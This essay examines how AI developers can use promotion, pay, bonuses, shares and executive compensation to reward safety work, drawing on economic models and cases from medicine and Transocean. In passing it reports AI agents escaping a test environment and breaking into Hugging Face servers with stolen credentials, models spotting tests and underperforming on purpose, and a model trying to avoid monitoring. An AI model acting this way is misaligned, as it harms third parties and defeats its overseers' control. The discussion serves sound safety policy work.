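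|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for every promotion | Engineers just below the standard | Whether someone did the required work adequately | Nearly everyone passes |
| Weighted criterion | People competing for a limited number of posts | How much better one person's safety work is than another's | The safety scores hardly vary, or are mostly error |
| Specialist ladder | Evaluation specialists | Depth of expertise and influence on others | Senior titles without authority |

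None of the three approaches has been tested directly at an AI developer. The most sensible combination is probably a minimum standard for everyone and a ladder for specialists. A developer could reserve the weighted criterion for posts that control releases, where there are few enough candidates for experts to read the work properly. The minimum standard has to account for opportunity. An engineer whose requests for computing time were refused shouldn't lose a promotion for not using it, and the manager who refused them should have to explain the refusal in her own promotion case.

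### Companies with few titles

Some AI developers have few formal ranks. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have called many of their technical employees "member of technical staff", whatever their experience. People at such companies can still gain or lose standing through the size of their projects, the number of people who work with them and their influence over the next training run.

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s about the women's movement, the activist Jo Freeman argued that groups without formal leaders still have an elite, whose power is harder to challenge because that power is undefined. AI developers could have a similar problem when a research director chooses a project leader in an afternoon, without a committee meeting where someone could ask about the candidate's safety record.

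Without introducing ranks, a company could define the few appointments that work like promotions, such as leading a training run or a release, and write down why it chose each person, including how that person has handled safety work. It could later use these notes to check whether people with good safety records ever get the large projects.

Having few titles can also be an advantage. If an engineer finds a serious flaw in a deception test in March, the company can put her in charge of rebuilding it in April, without waiting for an annual promotion round. This speed matters when the method she has mastered may be out of date in a year. But colleagues will notice if the company gives her two people and spare computing time while a new capability project gets thirty people.

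### Whether a panel can judge safety work

Promotion criteria that go beyond a simple minimum depend on people who can tell good safety work from bad. *TASTE* offers some evidence on how often such people agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 expert-labelled pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, and humans were estimated to match them 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would match them half the time, so human judgement was a little over halfway from guessing to perfect agreement.

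This is a reason for promotion panels not to rely on one reader. If three people each had a 77 per cent chance of matching the label and made their mistakes independently, their majority would match it about 87 per cent of the time. A majority of five would match it about 92 per cent of the time. Real panels will do less well, because colleagues often share tastes and can talk each other into the same mistake. Members should therefore write down their judgements before discussing a case, and at least one should come from outside the candidate's research group. An expert from another organisation could help if the company is willing to share confidential work with her.

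The result is also a reason not to let a small difference in safety scores decide between two candidates. A panel can probably recognise a careless evaluation more reliably than it can rank two good ones, which is another reason for a minimum standard. A 60 per cent match is too low for an AI model to choose between candidates, though it could help collect their work for the panel to read.

But *TASTE* doesn't show that panels would be wrong about 23 per cent of promotions. The judges compared proposals, while a promotion panel can look at finished work and see whether the test caught a failure, whether another team could repeat it and whether anyone still uses it. A panel also sees several pieces of work from each candidate, so misjudging one may not matter. The experts' labels are themselves opinions about which proposal is better, so someone who disagrees with them may be right.

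Experts also disagree about the quality of research outside safety. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Technology companies still treat papers accepted there as evidence of a researcher's ability. It would be inconsistent to exclude safety work from promotion decisions because experts disagree about it while accepting similar disagreement about other research.

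Even a careful panel will sometimes turn down the better candidate. The Chinese teachers put in less effort after repeated rejection, which suggests that the developer could lose some of that candidate's effort as well as promote the wrong person. A panel that rejects a specialist should tell her which piece of work fell short and what would have changed its decision, and let her apply again without waiting a full year.

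## Setting pay

A company that finds it hard to judge safety work for promotion would still have to measure that work to pay a bonus for it instead. Researchers would also have to divide their time between the work that earns the bonus and everything else the company rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of this trade-off and is the source of the term "multitask problem".

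### How a reward for one task crowds out another

In a simple version of the model, a researcher divides her time between capability work, which is easy to measure, and safety work, which is not. The company pays her a salary plus an amount *a* for each hour of capability work and *b* for each hour of safety work. Working longer costs her rest and free time, but the cost depends only on her total hours. She chooses her hours to get the most from:

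salary + (a × capability hours) + (b × safety hours) − cost of total hours

If an employee earns an extra *a* for each hour of capability work and *b* for each hour of safety work, and finds both equally tiring, she will spend all her time on capability work when *a* is larger. She will willingly do both only when the two are equal. If nobody can measure safety work, the company can't reward it, so *b* is zero and even a small reward for capability work draws all her time away from safety. The company can then get both kinds of work only by setting *a* to zero too and paying a fixed salary.

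Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so people on a fixed salary still work in this model. Within that limit, the researcher doesn't mind how she divides her hours and will follow her manager's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home renovation contracts, which rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and annoying. They suggest that such a bonus would make builders spend less time on the care and advice that a homeowner can't easily measure.

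Most researchers wouldn't abandon safety work for a dollar an hour, because they care about it to some extent. Suppose one of them values her first hour of safety work each month at $200 for her own reasons, and each further hour at $10 less. If capability work brings her $150 an hour, she stops after five hours of safety work. If the company wants ten, it could pay her $50 for each hour of safety work or cut the reward for capability work to $100 an hour.

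With these invented numbers, either change gets the company ten hours of safety work. The bonus costs $500 a month and requires someone to count safety hours, so she could earn it with ten careless ones. If the company weakens the capability reward instead, it doesn't have to measure safety work, and she still does that work for her own reasons. But she may work fewer hours overall, or leave for a rival that pays more for launches.

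How far to weaken the reward depends on how much the two tasks compete. If the company can measure capability work perfectly and safety work not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to:

best capability reward per hour = value of an hour of capability work − (safety hours lost per extra capability hour × value of an hour of safety work)

Suppose an hour of capability work is worth $300 to the company and an hour of safety work is worth $500. If each extra hour of capability work displaces 0.4 hours of safety work, the best reward for an hour of capability work is $300 − 0.4 × $500 = $100. If it displaces 0.7 hours, the same formula gives −$50, so the company should not reward capability work at all. The measure of capability work also contains errors, which lower the best reward further if staff dislike unpredictable pay.

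Safety and capability work can also help each other. A reinforcement learning engineer who removes ways to cheat from a training task may get a more capable model as well as a safer one. If an extra hour of capability work led people to do 0.2 hours *more* safety work, the best reward would rise to $400. A deception evaluation that delays a release is more likely to compete with capability work, so launch bonuses should do more damage to evaluations of this kind.

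The formula counts only what safety work is worth to the company. Safety work also prevents harm to people outside the company, so a company that followed the formula exactly could still reward capability work too strongly.

### A bonus against a promotion

The competing reward is often a better chance of promotion, which doesn't appear in any bonus plan. In an invented example, a promotion adds $300,000 a year to a researcher's pay, and 100 extra hours of capability work raise her chance of getting it by 5 percentage points. Those hours are worth 0.05 × $300,000 = $15,000 to her in the first year, or $150 an hour. The company offers her $2,000 for completing 40 hours of safety training, or $50 an hour, so she skips the training if she is choosing on money alone.

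| How promotion treats the safety hours | Capability work, per hour | Safety training, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| They don't count | $150 | $50 |
| They count a third as much as capability hours | $150 | $100 |
| They count equally | $150 | $200 |

When safety work counts equally toward promotion, 40 hours of it raise her chance of promotion by 2 percentage points, which is worth $6,000, and the bonus brings the total to $8,000. The bonus is then unnecessary, because without it the two kinds of work pay the same and she can choose the one she thinks matters more.

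The first-year figures understate the problem. If she expects to hold the senior post for four years, capability work is worth $600 an hour to her, before discounting for the delay. To match that with a bonus alone, the company would need to pay $24,000 for the 40-hour course. Changing what counts towards promotion would cost far less, provided the committee can judge safety work well enough to give it real credit.

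In the model, *a* can be something other than money, so the same problem arises if capability work is the only way to get projects, authority or computing time.

A company can also temporarily stop staff from doing capability work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that restrictions can replace rewards where performance is hard to measure. If a whole team stops capability work for two days before each release, nobody has to give up work towards promotion to spend that time on a deception evaluation.

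### Pay for certified skills

Some employers raise people's pay when they pass a test in a new skill, whatever job they are currently doing. *An empirical analysis of a skill-based pay program and plant performance outcomes* (Murray and Gerhart, 1998) examined 37 months of data from a manufacturing plant with such a scheme. Productivity was 58 per cent higher under the scheme, and the labour cost of each part was 16 per cent lower. The plant that paid for skills also had better quality results than a second plant.

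These effects are large, but only the quality results include a comparison with another plant, so any other change at the first plant could have contributed to the rise in productivity. The scheme also needed support from management. According to Business Psychology, a digest of workplace research, Murray advises employers to spend enough on training and certification tests, make appraisals prompt and unbiased, and schedule production flexibly. He thinks such plans work best in companies that are starting up or growing, as most AI developers are.

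*If you pay for skills, will they learn?* (Dierdorff and Surface, 2008) examined individuals over five years and found that skill-based pay was associated with skill development. The University of Arkansas' *Skill-Based Pay* reports other research, which found that the success of skill-based pay plans depended on the type of workplace and on support from supervisors and employees.

The evidence supports paying for skills that people then use. On a production line, a supervisor can move a newly certified worker to whichever machine is short of staff, so the worker soon uses the skill. A certificate in deception testing doesn't create a similar opening, so an engineer could earn it, collect the extra pay and return to capability work for the rest of the year.

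An AI developer could reserve the pay for people who pass the test and join a rota of evaluators. If it offers $10,000 a year and doing both takes 80 hours, the work pays $125 an hour, which nearly matches the first-year return on capability work in the promotion example. The certificate should expire after a year because the methods change quickly. This design is an inference from the factory research, and it suits running scripted evaluations better than inventing new ones, a skill that no standard test can certify.

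### Bonuses for measured quality

British family doctors provide much better evidence about paying skilled professionals for quality. From April 2004, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, the National Health Service paid their practices according to the points they earned for meeting targets, such as controlling patients' blood pressure. According to *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?*, the scheme increased doctors' incomes by 25 per cent. By its second year, the clinical targets alone could earn an average practice up to £68,750.

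Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, tracked 42 activities at English general practices. A financial incentive scheme that began in 2004 rewarded 23 of them. Quality had already been rising before then. In the scheme's first year, improvement sped up for 22 of the 23 rewarded activities, but it then levelled off. By 2006–7, 14 of them were still above the level projected from the earlier trend.

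The quality of unrewarded care kept improving at its usual rate for a year, then fell behind. Doran and colleagues found that by 2006–7 it was significantly below the level its earlier trend predicted, and they concluded that the gains in rewarded care had slightly held back the rest. The multitask model would predict this shortfall, although doctors did not abandon unrewarded care as the model's simplest version implies, and that care was still better than in 2001.

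The trend is a weak point in the study, because improvement might have slowed without the scheme. Every practice could join at the same time, so there was no comparison group outside the scheme. In a reply to critics, Doran and colleagues agreed that a trial would have been better than introducing the scheme everywhere.

Scotland later ended its scheme, in 2016, while England kept one. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 measures of recorded quality. Scotland did significantly worse than England on 12 of them after one year and on 10 after three years. The largest fall, of about 40 percentage points, was in ticking a box to record that a patient had a mental health care plan. Some doctors may have kept planning care but stopped ticking the box. However, control of blood pressure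 also got worse, which is harder to explain by a change in record-keeping.

Doctors can react quickly when payments change. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* finds that the uptake of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks for people with serious mental illness changed immediately when the payments for them stopped, and again when the payments returned. A few years of payment had not made the checks a lasting habit.

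The payments also had little to do with how much good each activity did. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments with estimates of the lives and healthy years that 28 activities could save. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by paying most for the evaluations that are simplest to score.

Family doctors resemble safety specialists more than factory workers do, since they are well paid, highly trained and often committed to the purpose of their work. The main difference is that medicine has good evidence about which routine tasks help patients. If a developer paid bonuses for tests covering five known kinds of deception, the doctors' results suggest that those tests would improve quickly and then level off, while work on a sixth kind might progress slightly more slowly than before. That may be acceptable in medicine, but in AI safety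 the sixth kind could be the one that causes an accident.

### Equal pay for safety and capability specialists

A developer that doesn't base pay on individual evaluations can still decide how much safety specialists earn compared with capability specialists. If capability specialists earn $300,000 a year more, anyone who could do either job gives up that amount every year by choosing safety. Equal pay would remove this penalty and could affect who works on safety, though it wouldn't give a specialist a reason to do extra work, such as reading another fifty transcripts.

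Research suggests that pay gaps do the most damage when people can't see a reason for them. *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2018) describes a month-long experiment with Indian manufacturing workers. In some teams everyone earned the same daily wage, while in others each member's wage depended on their earlier productivity. Working in an unequal team reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points, compared with earning the same wage in an equal-pay team. The gap had no noticeable effect where workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more.

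The quality of safety work is hard to see, so a gap between safety and capability pay could cause the same resentment, which may also lead people to leave. Card, Mas, Moretti and colleagues (2012) told some University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the typical person in their unit became less satisfied and more interested in finding another job, while higher earners were no happier. Neither experiment involved anyone as rich as staff at a leading AI developer, but people can mind being paid less than a colleague at any level of income.

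Anthropic rewards its seven cofounders almost equally. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that each owns between 1.4 and 1.5 per cent of the company, and that the company considers "internal parity" when it sets executive pay. The cofounders include Chris Olah, known for research on how models work internally, and Tom Brown, who is in charge of computing. A pay consultant told Gerut that equal treatment of founders is unusual and tends to disappear as pay becomes more closely linked to position. The founders' arrangement doesn't show how Anthropic's pay for safety researchers compares with its pay for capability researchers, and no AI developer seems to publish that comparison.

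Equal pay could be expensive, and a company would struggle to match each of its largest packages for capability researchers with one for a safety specialist. It would be more realistic to use the same salary bands for both groups and treat the few very large offers as exceptions. But if all the exceptions go to capability researchers, staff may see them as the real pay policy.

Equal pay can take different forms. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and use strong performance incentives only in the first. A capability engineer might earn $500,000 plus a bonus that averages $200,000, and a safety specialist a flat $700,000. But some safety work has to stay in the capability engineer's job, such as checking her own training tasks for ways a model could cheat, and her bonus would still draw her effort away from those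 checks.

### What shares can and can't motivate

Shares seem to avoid the multitask problem, since an accident would reduce their value and nobody has to measure safety work to pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a comparable case in fast-food restaurants, where franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales before costs, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive for sales or profit. They attribute the difference to the franchisee's ownership of the restaurant's long-term value, which gives her a reason to protect it while she pursues sales.

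A researcher owns far too little of an AI developer for this to work the same way. Suppose she has $10 million in shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, and an evaluation would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would cut the company's value by a tenth. The evaluation raises the company's expected value by $15 million, but the expected value of her shares rises by only $100. If the work takes 16 hours, she earns about $6 an hour, compared with $150 for capability work in the promotion example. Almost all the benefit goes to other shareholders, and she would gain the same $100 if a colleague did the evaluation.

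The calculation changes for a decision that affects everyone's shares at once. Suppose the staff together own 15 per cent of this company, and its leaders are considering a delay that would lower its value by 0.5 per cent. The delay would cost the staff more than $1.1 billion. The researcher can't prevent the delay alone, but thousands of colleagues have the same interest, and they can sign letters, question leaders at meetings or threaten to leave.

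In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful such a group can be. After the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and Altman was back within days. Employees had expected to be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have prevented the sale. Money is only one possible reason for signing. Many employees admired Altman, thought the board had behaved badly or didn't want to be the only one on their team who refused.

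Owning shares could also make staff more cautious as a group, if most of them expect to lose more from an accident than from a delay. This effect depends partly on when they can sell, because someone who can sell in March has less financial reason to worry about an accident in June.

### Executive pay

Executives have more influence than researchers over schedules, computing time and releases, so tying their pay to safety might remove obstacles that bonuses for individual researchers could not. The nearest precedent is Microsoft, which links its leaders' pay to security. But as of early December 2026, no AI developer seems to have publicly tied its executives' pay to the safety of its AI models.

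Anthropic has disclosed the most. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI, according to its *Form S-1*. Its executives' pay does not seem to depend on meeting this duty. Reuters' *Anthropic's Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) reports that the new share awards for Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, depend partly on their staying and partly on the public offering. Gerut calculates that the 2026 awards would be worth about $505 million to each of them if the company were valued at $2 trillion.

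Even a large safety condition would put little of their wealth at risk. If a fifth of those awards depended on safety, each executive could lose about $100 million. At the same valuation, each also owns shares worth nearly $30 billion, so the loss would equal about a third of one per cent of that holding. The condition might matter more as a public commitment, because the board would have to define safety, decide each year whether the executives had achieved it, and explain its decision to shareholders.

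OpenAI has disclosed less about pay because it is still a private company. It filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering in June (AP, 2026), but Altman has since said that it won't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He owns no direct stake in the company. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now calls this a mistake because it made people trust him less. Asked whether he was in it for power, he said that would be "closer to true" and spoke of having the most interesting and influential job in the world. A leader without a financial incentive evidently still has other strong motives, and some of those may also favour moving fast.

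Boards can attach unusual conditions to executives' pay, and investors sometimes ask for conditions tied to safety. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, gave Elon Musk two share awards that depend on its market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space (Gerut). In May 2026, Meta's shareholders were due to vote on asking the board to study whether it could link senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. The proposal's supporters put the co-filing investors' combined holdings at $800 million (PR Newswire, 2026). Child safety on social networks differs from dangerous behaviour in AI models, but in both cases a board would struggle to find a measure that executives could improve only by making people safer.

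"No serious accident this year" is a poor condition for executive pay, because a careless company will usually meet it by luck. A board could instead check three things that executives control directly: whether every release had its required evaluations, whether the company fixed the problems that outside testers found, and whether safety teams received the computing time they had been promised.

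The developer would also have to delay the payment, since a model's dangerous behaviour may appear long after its release. Banking regulators faced a similar problem with loans that looked profitable at first. From 2015, British rules required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. An AI developer could hold back part of an executive's shares for several years and cancel them if it learned that she had released a model without the required tests.

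### The case for leaving pay out

One can argue that pay should not depend on safety work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed salary is best when an essential part of the job can't be measured, and much of the best safety work can't be. A bonus could also crowd out people's own motivation, and it can't make up for a lack of computing time. Paying the doctors for some kinds of care seems to have slightly harmed the other care they gave.

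In *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) studied 36 practices in east London that could leave the national scheme without losing money, and 29 did. Their scores on the national targets fell only slightly afterwards. However, they moved to a local scheme that rewarded more holistic care, so their choice shows that doctors may dislike narrow targets. It doesn't show that they would do as well with no incentives, and Scotland's larger declines are a reason to doubt that they would.

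The best reply is that a company shouldn't leave safety out of pay decisions while it still rewards capability work with promotion, bonuses and more shares. In the hourly example, with no safety bonus, capability work pays $150 an hour and safety work pays nothing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that combination draws effort away from the unrewarded work. Their argument for a fixed salary applies only if the company also weakens its rewards for the measurable work.

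A company that accepts the argument for fixed salaries should therefore start with its launch bonuses. It could replace them with higher salaries for everyone on the team, including whoever ran the evaluations, so that nobody would lose a bonus if a deception test delayed a launch. Researchers who expect to earn more than their colleagues from launches might leave, and a rival could hire them within weeks. The company would badly want to keep some of them, which may explain why developers find it easier to announce a new safety bonus than to reduce the rewards it competes with.

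## Preventing gaming, concealment and fear of speaking up

Even if a company pays everyone a fixed salary, it needs some record of safety work to decide promotions and awards, so staff have a reason to make that record look good. They can satisfy a measure without serving its purpose, or keep bad news out of the record. They may also avoid safety work if it seems likely to get them into trouble. A bigger reward makes gaming and concealment more tempting and does little to reassure people who fear the consequences.

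### Meeting the measure without its purpose

Any reward gives people a reason to look for the easiest way to earn it. People can collect certificates without using what they learned, and a reward for completed evaluations encourages them to choose ones that the model will pass. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. An engineer with one free day will tend to pick a test she already knows how to run, and may be glad if it is also unlikely to delay her colleagues.

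A reward scheme that counts evaluations gives the same credit for a weak test as for a strong one. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model deceives its users in some situations. One test takes half a day and catches 20 per cent of deceptive models. Another takes two days and catches 80 per cent, and neither raises false alarms. The short test has a 6 per cent chance of holding up the release, compared with 24 per cent for the long one. But the chance that the model is deceptive is still 26 per cent after a clean result from the short test, compared with 8 per cent after a clean result from the long one.

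Too few runs can also make a test easy to pass. If a model lies in 2 per cent of the situations a test creates, 50 runs have a 36 per cent chance of producing no lies. With 200 runs, the chance is below 2 per cent.

In 2010, the offshore drilling company Transocean tied part of its executives' bonus to how many employees completed training in business software it was introducing, according to its *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual filing. Completion reached 98 per cent, which earned double the target payment. This part carried only 7 per cent of the weight in the bonus plan, but it supplied about 14 of the 44.8 percentage points that the executives received, as several other parts paid nothing that year.

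Whole organisations can also analyse hazards without taking the work seriously. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people whose work involved possible harms from AI systems. One consultant complained that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer staff.

A developer should be suspicious if the number of certificates rises but the number of people running evaluations doesn't, or if teams keep choosing the same few tests. It should worry more if outside testers find failures that its own tests missed. A high pass rate is harder to interpret, because the models may really be safe. The developer can check the test by running it on a model that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. If that model also passes, passing the test is very weak evidence that a model is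 safe.

The best remedy is probably to have someone other than the release team choose the test. Reviewers also need a standard for judging it. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), asks for internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate in the test setting, and external validity, meaning that it is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Developers can support internal validity with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and a detailed reading of the model's outputs. They can support external validity by documenting how the test setting differs from the real world. The chapter's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming, so a test that models can easily recognise may be too easy to pass.

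People can fill in a form about validity mechanically, so reviewers should also rerun a random sample of evaluations. If they rerun one in ten, someone who submits five careless evaluations a year has about a 41 per cent chance of having at least one checked. That may be enough to deter people who care about their reputation.

### Hiding bad news

A reward for having few incidents has a different weakness, because an employer usually sees only the incidents that people report:

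reported incidents = actual incidents × share that people report

Staff can lower the number of reported incidents by preventing incidents or by not reporting them. Suppose one team has 10 incidents in a year and reports 9, while another has 20 and reports 6. A bonus for the fewest reported incidents would go to the second team, even though it had twice as many incidents.

Problems are probably easy to conceal at an AI developer. Only one or two people may have read the transcript in which a model tried to avoid monitoring, and they can persuade themselves that the behavior was a glitch. If reporting a problem reduces a bonus shared by the whole team, the person who reports it also costs her colleagues money.

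Employers in other industries have long used incentives like this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, reviewed incentives for avoiding workplace injuries in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The review distinguishes rate-based programmes, which reward low rates of reported injury or illness, from behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as recommending safety improvements. GAO estimated that 22 per cent of US manufacturers had a rate-based programme and 14 per cent a behaviour-based one, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), a summary for the health industry. Only 25 per cent had any such programme, so at least 11 per cent had both.

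It is plausible that rate-based programmes suppress injury reports, but the evidence is weak. Several experts linked certain programmes to under-reporting, but only two of the six studies that GAO identified examined reporting, and neither found a relationship. Concealment is hard to study because researchers need an independent way to find unreported injuries. Nobody can say how much reporting an AI developer would lose under such a programme.

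The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, nevertheless prefers rewards for participation. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) quotes its advice to reward workers for identifying hazards or helping to investigate injuries and near misses. OSHA's examples include T-shirts for members of safety committees and modest rewards for suggestions. It also suggests a party when a company completes its safety training. A party of this kind rewards attendance, as Transocean did with its software course.

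### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Safety made up a quarter of Transocean executives' target bonus that year, split equally between an incident rate and a severity rate. The incident rate counted injuries and illnesses that needed more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. The severity rate scored each incident by how serious it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death.

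| Year | Incident rate | Severity rate | Deaths | Safety part of the bonus, as a share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 (43.5 by the later method) | 2 | 0% |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | 0% |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | 67.4% |

Transocean's incident rate fell each year while the number of deaths rose. Its report for 2009 described that year's rate as its "best-ever" in the same sentence that mentioned the four deaths. A year later, the company told shareholders that 2010 was the "best year in safety performance" in its history. The US securities regulator asked for a fuller basis for that statement, according to a letter from Transocean (2011).

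Both rates could improve in such a year because a fall in minor injuries could easily outweigh a disaster. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 recorded cases, of which the nine deaths made up at most nine. Even if each death also added 30 to the severity total, together they contributed 270 out of 7,133, or less than 4 per cent.

The managers responsible for a rig or other site also scored the severity of incidents there, which gave them a chance to play incidents down, although the company reviewed the scores. These figures don't show that anyone at Transocean did so or hid an injury. They show that the worst event the measure could have covered barely affected it.

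Transocean's bonus formula would have paid 115 per cent of the safety target for 2010. The chief executive recommended paying nothing for the incident rate, and a committee of the board agreed, which reduced the payment to 67.4 per cent. The committee had paid nothing for safety in the previous two years, although there were fewer deaths, and in 2009 it cancelled the executives' whole bonus. After widespread press coverage, senior executives said they would donate their 2010 safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

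An AI developer could repeat this mistake by rewarding a fall in the number of harmful answers or minor faults. Those numbers may be worth tracking, but they can improve in the same year that a model breaks into another company's computers. A board should assess rare, severe events separately and decide before the year begins how they will affect executives' bonuses. If it waits until afterwards, the executives whose pay is at stake could influence the decision.

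### Paying people to find hazards

Paying employees for discovering hazards gives them a reason to report problems rather than hide them. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed someone who had worked at a company that invited employees to report potential failures. Employees received a bonus if a failure they had reported later occurred. This is one person's account of one company, and it doesn't show whether the bonus produced more reports or better ones.

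If a bonus is paid only when a reported weakness causes a failure within a year, nobody can earn it by inventing risks. But the bonus also rewards researchers more when the company ignores their warnings. Suppose a researcher reports a weakness that has a one in 50 chance of causing a failure within the year, and the bonus is $20,000. Her report is worth $400 to her on average if the company ignores it and nothing if the company fixes the weakness. She should earn more when the company acts on her warning.

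A developer could pay or credit an engineer for reporting a hazard once someone outside her team confirms that it is real, for instance by reproducing the behaviour. Many software companies already reward outsiders this way for reporting security flaws, and pay more for serious ones. These rewards still need limits, because paying for each confirmed hazard encourages people to report one problem as several. An engineer could also earn money from a flaw she introduced herself. It would be safer to reserve rewards for hazards in other people's work and promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake of their own.

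The American aviation regulator makes a similar promise. Pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though the promise does not cover crimes or accidents.

Some companies may not want hazard reports. Martelaro and colleagues heard that organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards in case they became culpable for what they found. The researchers approached 37 people but interviewed only eight, two of whom asked to see the questions in advance. The researchers suspect that worries about legal liability were part of the reason. If a developer's lawyers tell staff to avoid writing down what could go wrong, a reward for hazard reports will achieve little.

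Rewards for reporting also change what a low count of reports means. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight units in two hospitals and found higher recorded rates of drug errors in units whose nurses rated their managers more highly. She had expected better-run teams to make fewer errors, and she attributed the result to nurses in those units feeling able to discuss their mistakes. Eight units is a very small sample, but the result is a good reason to be curious about a team that never reports anything.

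Other warning signs are severity scores that cluster just below the level that triggers a review, and problems that the developer first hears about from customers or outside testers. The developer can assign severity scoring to someone with no stake in the release. It can also compare each team's reports with an independent search of a sample of that team's logs. If the search finds four problems and the team had reported only one of them, the developer has a rough idea of how many problems go unreported.

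### When penalties outweigh rewards

People who want to use their expertise may still keep quiet because they expect speaking up to hurt them. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in various industries. About 85 per cent had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Many feared that others would see them as negative or that they would damage a relationship they valued. The standard questionnaire on training transfer could miss this fear because its scale for negative personal outcomes covers trouble for *not* using the training.

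A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 raised this question in practice. That July, some of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

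OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The company said an internal investigation had confirmed this and that the conduct had broken the trust its work depends on. On 9 October, after the researchers published their own account, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no more specific reasons, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

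The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they acted "within the working norms of the time" and did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking information to the press about new model designs. Each of them describes a different situation:

| Researcher | Work at issue | The researcher's account |
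|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI was still developing its policies, and he tried to follow them as they stood |
| Balesni | An agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting | She had asked IT to remove the access, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

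Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but talking to METR was his job (Chan). Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two other supporters of whistleblowers (2026), quotes that remark. Balesni believes that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, which OpenAI denies.

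Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company that shares confidential material with outside evaluators needs its staff to follow rules about what they share. But if the three researchers' account is accurate, they were doing the work OpenAI had asked them to do.

The three also say that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak and to work as they used to. They can hear from those colleagues, but they are also parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that could confirm their claim.

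### Why the effect may not depend on who is right

We can fairly safely infer that dismissals like these can discourage people from using safety expertise, whichever account is correct. Someone deciding whether to call an outside evaluator acts on what she believes might happen to her, and the cautious choice is to say nothing. If the three broke clear rules, a colleague who doesn't know which rules they broke or what they shared can't tell whether her own call would be safe. If they broke no rules, she has even more reason to worry.

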